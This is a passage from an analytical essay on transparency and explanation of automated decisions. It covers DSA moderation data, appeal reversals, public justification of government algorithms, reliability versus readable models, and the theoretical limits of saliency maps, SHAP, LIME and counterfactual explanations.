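| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube filed about one statement in the database for every 175 actions it reported. Its users may still have received their statements, since a platform can notify a user without filing anything there. But nobody can use the database to study the decisions missing from it.

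Platforms also gave conflicting accounts of automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated, while TikTok marked 91 per cent of its statements that way. X claimed to have made nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X took a median of 31 days to file its statements, although the law requires platforms to file without undue delay. Its transparency report was among the best of the eight, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce the report and the statements.

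These findings support the claim that each kind of information can check the other. If X had published only its report, it would have looked like one of the most open platforms. However, the comparison cannot show which source is correct, because the database does not link its entries to particular posts or users.

The reports also contain error rates that could help a user judge a statement of reasons. Facebook reports an accuracy of 1.0000, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. If 50 posts in a million broke the rules, the system would flag 27 posts, 26 of them correctly, and miss 24. That is only 25 errors in a million posts, so its accuracy would round to 1.0000 even though it missed almost half of the violations.

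Precision, the share of flagged posts that actually break the rules, is the useful figure for someone whose post has been removed. By the platforms' own figures, about 4 in 100 of the posts that Facebook's system flags don't break the rules, compared with about 14 in 100 for YouTube's. The EU also requires platforms to report these figures for each official language, because a system that works well in German may work badly in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram reported them for all 24.

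Regulators know about many of these problems. Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator, reports that its investigations focused on inadequate statements of reasons, complaint systems and procedures for reporting illegal content. On 2 December, the European Commission and the largest platforms discussed category labels and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

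### How often platforms' decisions are reversed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 per cent of them. Outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

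Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned 74 per cent of platforms' decisions, up from 59 per cent in its previous report. Some of these disputes concern posts that a platform refused to take down, so the figure does not measure only wrongful removals.

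Reversal rates also do not measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 of them wrongly. If half of the wronged users appeal, along with 23,000 users whose posts did break the rules, the platform should reverse about 30 per cent of the appealed decisions. With the same 23,000 other appeals, it should also reverse about 30 per cent if it wrongly removed 200,000 posts but only one wronged user in twenty appealed. An auditor could tell these situations apart by checking a random sample of removals.

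It is also unclear how much the statements of reasons contributed to the successful appeals. A user who knows that her holiday photograph is harmless can appeal without understanding why the platform removed it. The most direct test of whether explanation helps people contest decisions would be to compare users who received a specific reason with those who received "other violation", but none of the reversal figures separate the two groups.

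Redress through the outside bodies can also fail after someone has received an explanation and found a forum. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that it needed for disputes and received two. Its decisions are not binding, and it says there is little information on how often platforms carry them out. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was not allowing users to challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, concludes that the system is operational but needs better cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. The main difficulties it lists include exchanging case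 information and implementing decisions.

Some experimental evidence suggests that outside review can improve the original decisions. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated the conditions of content moderation and found that adding a dispute process made the provider's decisions more accurate. But outcomes in the game were binding, and complainants paid a significant fee that they recovered only if they won. The EU's Digital Services Act made decisions non-binding and any user fee optional and nominal. All eleven dispute bodies are now free to users, while platforms pay whether they win or lose. Sullivan and colleagues think this rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. Their paper draws on their work with an industry group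 of platforms, which have an interest in lower costs, but they are right that the experiment tested a different system from the one the EU adopted.

### Applying the model to other decisions

Under the DSA, platforms issue reasons for automated decisions in enormous numbers and file them in a common format. A regulator could ask lenders to do the same, with a coded entry for every refusal. Lenders make far fewer decisions than platforms, so volume would not be a serious obstacle.

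The high reversal rates may not carry over to lending. A reviewer can compare a deleted post with the platform's rules and decide whether it broke them. When a loan is refused, a reviewer can check the applicant's records and recalculate her score, but cannot see whether she would have repaid. Platforms also based 99 per cent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms, so many successful appeals probably show that a platform misapplied its rules, without showing whether those rules were good.

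A credit database would also need information that the DSA database lacks. Finding the gap in Kirat and colleagues' hiring example requires knowing how many men and women applied. The DSA database records restrictions, but not the posts that platforms left alone or the characteristics of the people who wrote them, so it can't show whether moderation falls more heavily on one group of users. Lenders would have to report both approvals and refusals by group, and would probably have to give the detailed records to a regulator rather than publish them, to protect applicants' privacy.

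Chatbots fit the model less well. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That status brings a duty to publish transparency reports. The duty to file statements of reasons, however, falls on online platforms and concerns restrictions on users' content and accounts, so it would not give someone an explanation of why a chatbot had advised her against applying for a loan.

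## The case that neither is the right demand

Some critics think that neither disclosure nor explanation is the right demand. Some of them would instead ask the officials responsible for a system to defend it publicly, others would ask for proof that it works, and others would ask for a model simple enough to need no separate explanation.

### Public justification

Suppose a child protection agency takes a child into care because software has rated the home as dangerous. It tells the parents that they would get the child back if they stopped drinking and moved to another neighbourhood. They now know how to change the outcome, which is what supporters of counterfactual explanations promise. But few parents could refuse, and these parents can't ask why moving house would make the child safer. Pamuk uses a similar example to argue that a counterfactual can increase both people's power to get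 what they want and the state's power over them.

Human caseworkers set conditions too, but Pamuk thinks software makes the dependence worse. Parents can argue with a caseworker, whose conditions are more likely to make sense to them than ones based on a statistical pattern. Families who follow the software's advice also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. Somebody also has to choose which of many possible counterfactuals the parents receive. Officials are being paternalistic if they pick the change they think is best for the family, but if they let the software pick the smallest numerical change, nobody has considered the family's interests.

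However, withholding the counterfactual wouldn't free the parents, because the agency would still judge them on the same grounds and they would have to guess what those were. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual widens what people can achieve. Her objection is a good reason to offer several options, explain each condition and name someone who can waive it. It is also weaker when the condition is to save another $3,000.

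She objects that a technical description of a model's inputs, parameters and feature weights gives the public too much detail and too little help interpreting it. Officials often can't interpret it either, so they hire specialists, frequently from the company that built the system. These specialists choose what to simplify and what to leave out. When they test for bias, they must also decide what counts as fair, a political choice they weren't elected to make.

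Defenders of disclosure can reply that secrecy gives these specialists even more power. Once an agency publishes its data and methods, university researchers and journalists can check what its contractor says. Pamuk herself concludes only that disclosure needs other mechanisms alongside it to keep experts in check.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made an earlier and broader criticism in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which describes ten limits of transparency. They object to the assumption that anyone who can see a system can understand and govern it. Exposure changes little if the organisation can live with the embarrassment and nobody has the power to punish it. If corruption continues after everyone has read about it, the public may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also think looking inside an algorithm reveals too little, because its effects depend on the people, data and institutions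 around it.

An official's public defence of a system could be just as ineffective if the audience could not remove the official or stop the system. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, and Pamuk accepts that this also applies to her own proposal.

### What officials should defend

The table applies Pamuk's five possible targets of justification to the UK's A-level grades in 2020, when the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades.

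| What officials could justify | Example question about the grades |
|---|---|
| The outcome in one case | Why did this student get a B? |
| The decision rule | Why should her school's past results affect her grade? |
| The goal | Why keep this year's grades in line with earlier years'? |
| How, and how well, the makers built the system to meet the goal | How accurately would the method have predicted earlier exam results? |
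| The effects across society | Which schools' students lost the most? |

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure mostly address the individual outcome and the decision rule. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the system's goal, how well the system meets it, and its effects across society. One reason is that a machine-learned rule may rest on patterns that make no intuitive sense even to experts, so officials may not be able to say why a particular variable should matter. They can still say why they wanted the system, which errors they tried hardest to avoid, and who is worse off as a result.

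Pamuk also thinks the public should decide whether the defence is good enough. Checking a system against existing law is mainly a task for lawyers and technical experts. But an algorithm that creates new winners and losers resembles a new budget or a change to welfare benefits, which officials have to defend politically. They may appeal to partisan values that some citizens reject. Pamuk disagrees with Binns here because she thinks his appeal to values nobody could reasonably reject leaves citizens too little to argue about.

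### Three government systems

The A-level algorithm combined each school's past grades with the school's ranking of its current students. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, its best chemistry student would have had little chance of getting it, however good her work was. A counterfactual explanation might have shown her only that she would have received the grade at a school with better past results. A list of variables would have shown that school size was a factor, but not whether it should have been.

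The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the grade distribution close to previous years'. People could then connect this choice with the losses at state schools. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned. Pamuk points out that the algorithm had not broken any law. The public objected because the algorithm favoured private schools.

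This is her strongest case, though she may overstate how much the official justifications contributed to the protests. Students knew what grades they had expected, and so many were disappointed at once that the problem was obvious, unlike a pattern in a bank's separate refusals. The public also needed system-level figures on which types of school had lost out.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a better test of openness. When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the tool calculates a risk score from records that include mental health treatment, homelessness, jail and earlier contact with child welfare. Staff use the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published its methods and much of its data. It also commissioned two external evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the staff at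 work.

Experts still disagree about the tool. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias of that kind. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and argued that staff had reduced their effect by distrusting the scores. The writer Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool discriminates against poor families. Pamuk thinks this debate has remained largely academic because county officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected.

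Some of the disagreement may be about facts, though, which a public defence wouldn't settle. If staff override enough of a tool's biased scores, the final decisions can be less biased than the scores. An evaluator who studied the decisions and a critic who studied the scores could then both be right. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this without the county's openness. But the research can't settle how many needless investigations are worth accepting to find one more child in danger, and the county should have to answer that question in public.

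Pamuk's third case is the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revokes the visas of those it identifies. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration law as the reason, and later mentioned only a criminal records check. It didn't show students the evidence against them or say how it was using AI.

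A counterfactual might tell a student which phrases she should have deleted, and that would teach other students to censor themselves. Technical disclosure might reveal the kind of language model used and the phrases it weighted most heavily. If verses from the Quran were among them, people would suspect bias but might not be able to tell whether the context explained the weighting. Pamuk would ask how the department defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the system, and whether nationals of some countries lost their visas more often. She would also ask how the department weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

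These are better questions, but an accused student also needs to know which posts the government held against her. If she never wrote them, a public debate about the definition of terrorism won't help her. She also can't vote, and many American voters might accept a policy that treats her unfairly. Pamuk expects courts to protect individual rights alongside the political process, and the student would need an explanation of her own case to use a court. The government has offered neither disclosure nor justification, so this example can't show which works better in practice.

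### Justification and disclosure

Much of what Pamuk asks for is system-level information. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a proposal called design publicity, under which organisations would disclose a system's goals, the values and trade-offs in its design, and how well it meets those goals. Supporters of the proposal call this transparency, and the disclosure is meant to let the public assess whether the system's decisions are justified.

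Pamuk also wants someone to defend the choices. If a county published that its tool sends investigators to nine safe families for every child found in danger, an official would still have to argue that nine is acceptable and answer questions about it. But without the published figure, nobody could tell whether the official was describing the system accurately, so her proposal makes most sense as an addition to system-level transparency.

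Others want justifications for individual decisions too. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and contestation than seeing how the algorithm works. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want to add justifications to the explanations that affected people receive, and argue that justifications influence whether people accept or contest a decision. Justifying individual decisions would fill a gap in Pamuk's proposal, since an agency with a fair system can still misread one family's file.

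### Tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. For years surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it.

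The philosopher Alex John London used this history in 2019 to argue that doctors should judge AI by its tested performance. As Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London warned that putting explainability ahead of accuracy could leave diseases undiagnosed. Suppose an opaque system misses 4 per cent of tumours and a readable one misses 7 per cent. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, the readable system would miss 300 more.

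Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a more formal basis. They imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, doctors are justified in believing its results if it is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from four sources:

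- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications
- the record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue against using other software to explain opaque models. If a second program produces a heat map showing what the first one responded to, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. They don't abandon transparency altogether, though. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that reliability doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

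The comparison with medicines also depends on public information. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports a 2022 discussion in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Boris Babic agreed that people overvalue mechanistic explanations. Babic observed that patients take prescribed drugs without understanding the biology because they trust the regulatory process. That process relies on trial results, approved uses and reports of side effects, which all concern the drug as a whole. The reliability view is therefore an argument against requiring decision-level explanations, but it gives regulators and doctors more reason to demand system-level evidence.

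Testing works best where a system repeats the same task thousands of times, everyone agrees on the goal, and the right answer later becomes known. Reading scans for tumours comes close to this, because a biopsy can often confirm the result. London would allow each system only for the tasks on which it had passed such tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

### Where testing falls short

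A system can pass a test that doesn't match the decision it is used for. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. London replied that the network was reliable for predicting deaths under existing care, and that hospitals should not use it for a different decision. This advice is sound, but staff can follow it only if they notice that the decision is different, which they could do by reading a simple model before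 any patient came to harm.

It is hard to test a system on rare cases because there are too few of them. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error. A hospital group can collect that many ordinary chest scans, but not that many scans of a disease it sees twice a year.

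A model can also become less reliable over time, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer model that correctly treats a postcode as a warning sign because a factory there is releasing toxins. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may diagnose severe cancer too often in that area. Doctors might not notice, because a patient who had an unnecessary operation looks the same as one the operation cured.

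For some decisions, nobody ever learns the right answer. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, and no later test could show what grade each student would have earned in the cancelled exams. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions in general by their outcomes, to secure the benefits that people hoped to get from explanations. Its examples include mortgages and sentencing, where people disagree about which outcomes are good. A judge with an accurate forecast of reoffending still has to decide how much risk would justify keeping someone in prison.

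Disagreement about goals arises in medicine too. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms to avoid the side effects. Both groups could trust the warning and say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing a result without justifying any particular treatment. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system may already contain the choice of treatment. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to tell whether the recommendation is based on the assumption that she would accept severe pain for a slightly longer life.

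Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but still sees reasons to want explanations. High-risk systems usually advise a person, and in experiments people sometimes ignore accurate advice or follow bad advice. Explanations might help them tell the difference, though he acknowledges that the usual ones have shown little or no benefit. Organisations also need to correct mistakes after a decision, and people who dispute the reasoning behind it need to know what it was. His compromise is to let opaque systems support a decision as long as the person making it can explain it without relying on them. For example, a radiologist could use software to find a suspicious area and then base her diagnosis on what she sees there.

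Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, also answer the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They observe that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If so, the black box may save fewer patients in practice because doctors ignore it. This argument is weaker where doctors could learn to trust the black box after seeing good trial results.

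### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model can't match it perfectly, since a perfect match would make the opaque model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

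Even an explanation that predicts every output can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation based on race might match many of the predictions. A defendant would then read that the model rated him as dangerous because he was black, although it had never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS when it fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Even if she is right, the scores could still have harmed black defendants more, because a system can do that without using race.

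Babic gives a simpler example of a reason that fits a decision without explaining it. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and a clerk reports that it was because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. Wearing an orange shirt may correlate with being denied parole, but the prisoner learns nothing from the clerk's answer about what the judge was thinking.

COMPAS also illustrates the practical problems with complexity. It doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and adjust for it. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes,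 predicts rearrest just as accurately. Companies have little reason to offer such a model, because it is hard to charge for a rule that anyone can copy.

Defenders of after-the-fact explanations reply that approximations can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A doctor may benefit from an explanation that is usually right, since she can check the patient herself. A wrong explanation is more serious for a defendant, and Rudin's argument is mainly about high-stakes decisions like those defendants face.

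But a readable rule isn't necessarily fair. The A-level algorithm was a fixed procedure that people could understand without explanation software, and many were angry once they understood it.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again.

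Comparisons by other researchers mostly find that readable models lose little accuracy, but the loss is not always zero. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than readable models, but by a limited amount. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. However, that study didn't find readable models inherently easier to explain, which is a problem for Rudin's argument.

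Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. If a bank decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions. The bank might reasonably accept that to be able to find its errors, but a cancer clinic might not accept a similar loss.

Newer methods have narrowed the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models. *XNNTab* (2025) describes its neural network for tabular data as interpretable. The network beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that those models had been losing some accuracy. It matched all the opaque models in the main comparison on two datasets and fell slightly behind the best ones on another. But it is still a neural network, so a loan applicant couldn't work through it on paper as she could a scorecard.

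In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with one another, so their results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model over an opaque one. For predicting quantities, such as the size of a loss, some methods were consistently better. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data didn't help predict which would do best. A lender that wants a readable model may therefore have to try several methods. Methods that search for especially simple models also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The extra time is probably acceptable for a bank that trains a credit model a few times a year.

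### Language models

Rudin's claim about accuracy is hardest to extend to language models. A letter explaining why someone missed two payments isn't organized into columns of data, and nobody can reduce a large language model's handling of it to three rules. The model's written reasoning may look like a readable rule, but, unlike a scoring formula, it may not be what produced the answer.

A lender could still keep the decision readable by using the language model only to extract facts. Take the applicant who scored 1.7 when she needed 2.6. Suppose the bank's formula ignores missed payments caused by illness, and the language model records from her letter that illness caused both of hers. Her score rises to 2.7 and the bank approves the loan. The outcome depends on how an opaque model read the letter, but a loan officer can check that one entry against the letter in a minute, which is much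 easier than checking a language model's overall assessment of her application.

A scorecard can replace a black box only when people can list in advance the facts that matter. If a caseworker asks a language model to summarise a family's 300-page file, the summary's omissions may influence her decision, but no scorecard can do the summary's job. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless absolutely necessary, and doubts that it ever is. This rule is reasonable for a loan that a short formula can decide, but it would require the caseworker to read all 300 pages herself. Whether that is better for the family depends on how many other files she has to read that day.

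## Whether explanations describe how the decision was made

The bank in the running example can check any explanation against its three-term formula. This isn't possible with a large neural network, so researchers have had to test explanations indirectly, for example by damaging a model on purpose to see whether its explanations change.

Every use of a decision-level explanation depends on whether the explanation describes how the decision was made. If it is unfaithful, an applicant may spend three years saving towards the wrong target, and a developer may try to fix a part of the model that was working.

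### Early tests of attributions

The best-known early tests concerned saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most in an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a faithful map should change when the model does. They first replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the networks had learned was left. In a second test, they trained new networks to memorise training images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image.

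Plain gradients and GradCAM produced clearly different maps after the researchers randomised layers of the network, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. For a picture of a bird, the integrated gradients maps still showed the bird's outline after several layers had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced pictures that looked much like some of the saliency maps. A doctor could easily mistake such a picture for evidence that a network had examined the right part of a scan.

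*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results of the first test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed on images designed to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful either, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared explanation methods with one another. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count toward refusing a loan in one explanation and toward approval in another.

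Krishna and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on several models and datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset, which has 20 features compared with seven in the COMPAS data. However, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with large patches instead of single pixels. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the respondent did not know.

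Disagreement alone doesn't show that either explanation is wrong. For the refused applicant, LIME ranks missed payments first, with a coefficient of −0.5, and the account balance last, with 0.3. SHAP ranks the balance first and gives it the opposite sign, at −0.6. Both describe the formula correctly, because LIME gives its slopes and SHAP divides up the gap between this applicant and the average one. But Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The difference between slopes and gaps exists for both, so it probably doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

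### What attributions cannot reveal

A feature can have a positive attribution even when more of it would lower the score, though people often read a positive attribution as a sign that more would help. Suppose a credit model uses only the number of credit cards a person holds, and its score rises up to three cards and falls after that. An applicant with three cards scores 5, and the average score is 4, so SHAP gives her cards an attribution of +1. A fourth card would still lower her score.

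Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

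The proof uses two models, one in which a slightly higher income raises the applicant's score and one in which it lowers it. The attribution also depends on how each model scores people with very different incomes, so the researchers can adjust those scores until income receives the same attribution in both models. Someone who sees only the attribution then can't tell which model the bank uses. If a rule for reading attributions is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every model in which more income helps, it is right at most 20 per cent of the time for some model in which more income hurts. A rule that ignored the attribution and randomly answered "helps" 80 per cent of the time would be just as accurate.

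The theorem assumes that the model could come from a fairly wide range of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and that the baseline includes people unlike the applicant. It doesn't apply if she knows the model is linear. It also describes the worst case, so explanation methods might do better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets, moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, and recorded which direction raised the output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction little better than chance. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

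One recommended approach is to ask a specific question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a bank that wants to know whether another $3,000 in savings would help an applicant can add that amount to the balance and run the model again, without calculating an attribution.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when some features carry nearly the same information, such as late payments and heavy card use. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate models on the same data, and one relies mainly on late payments while the other relies mainly on card use. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the bank switches between them, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one. The only other choice is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the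 ranking incomplete.

The effect can be large. In the paper's idealised formula for gradient-boosted trees, one of two correlated features receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 the ratio is more than five, although the formula needed a correction to match experiments. A refused applicant could therefore receive a different main reason after the bank retrained its model, even if her finances and the model's accuracy had not changed and each explanation was faithful to the model in use at the time.

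### When an explanation is informative

A bank could tell the applicant that it refused her because her score was below the pass mark. This is a faithful explanation, but it adds nothing to the refusal. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when an explanation adds something, and conclude that the usual methods do so only if the recipient knows that the model is sufficiently simple. Their definition of "informative", from a version revised in November 2026, has several steps:

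1. Start with F, the set of all models that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows.
2. She learns her own result, which leaves the models that would have given her that result. Call this set F_predict.
3. She receives the explanation, which leaves the models that would also have produced that explanation. Call this set F_explain.
4. Draw a random sample S of other people, and list every pattern of results that the models in each set could give them.

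The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

Pr[ F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ] > 0

where F|S means the patterns that the models in F can produce on S, and ⊊ means that the first list is strictly shorter because the explanation has removed something from it. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a way the bank might treat other people. This is a low bar. An explanation passes even if it reveals how the model treats only a tiny group of people very similar to the applicant.

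Many explanations still fail to describe how the decision was made. Suppose a bank adds a ripple to its formula, 0.001 × sin(1000x), where x is income in tens of thousands of dollars. The ripple never changes a score by more than 0.001, so nobody would notice it. But the slope with respect to income, which used to be 0.4 everywhere, now varies between −0.6 and 1.4 over tiny distances. A gradient explanation gives the slope at one exact income, so it could suggest that earning more would hurt the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and informative if the slope is limited and can't change too quickly. This ripple would affect LIME less, because LIME fits its line across a neighbourhood, where most of the ripple cancels out.

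SHAP fails for a different reason. The software fills in some features with other people's values, so the result depends on the model's average output and on how the model treats people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as her balance of $3,000. A decision tree with no limit on its branches can treat those people one way and someone with a balance of $3,001 another way. This can happen even when the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, which is the case where SHAP recovers each effect exactly.

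The problem with counterfactuals can be shown on a map, with account balance running from left to right and age from bottom to top. One dot marks the refused applicant, at $3,000, and a second dot directly to its right marks the counterfactual in her letter, at $6,000. On one version of the map, a vertical line just to the left of the second dot separates refusals from approvals. She can save more than $6,000, or take two years to do it, and still get the loan. On the other version, the second dot sits on a tiny island of approvals surrounded by refusals. If she saved $6,100 or was a year older, she would be refused. The letter is accurate on both maps, and she can't tell which one describes the bank's model. Günther and colleagues draw the second kind of map from a random forest, a common type of model for tabular data.

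A counterfactual becomes informative if it is the closest possible one, because the applicant then knows that the model refuses everyone closer to her. But the software normally searches for a close case without guaranteeing that it is the closest. The score at the counterfactual can also help if the bank says how fast scores can change. In the original formula, the applicant would score 2.9 with a balance of $7,000, 0.3 above the pass mark. If she knows that a $1,000 change in her balance never changes the score by more than 0.3, she knows that the bank would approve her at any balance between $6,000 and $8,000.

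Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove, for their main negative results, that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative. The three applicants could reconstruct the bank's weights from their letters because they assumed that the score was a weighted sum. If the score could have been any function, the letters would have shown only what happened at the balances they listed.

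These results apply to tabular data, assume that the software calculates each explanation exactly, and consider only what the recipient can conclude with certainty. An applicant may reasonably think that her bank is unlikely to use a model full of tiny islands. The theorems don't contradict her, but they show that her confidence comes from this assumption rather than from the explanation. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or looking for faults, where a wrong lead does little harm. For decisions about people, they want providers to add information about how simple or stable the model is. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues have since proposed are one way to supply it.

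These limits apply even when the provider is honest. Günther and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can also choose a model whose explanations always look harmless.

### What written reasoning leaves out

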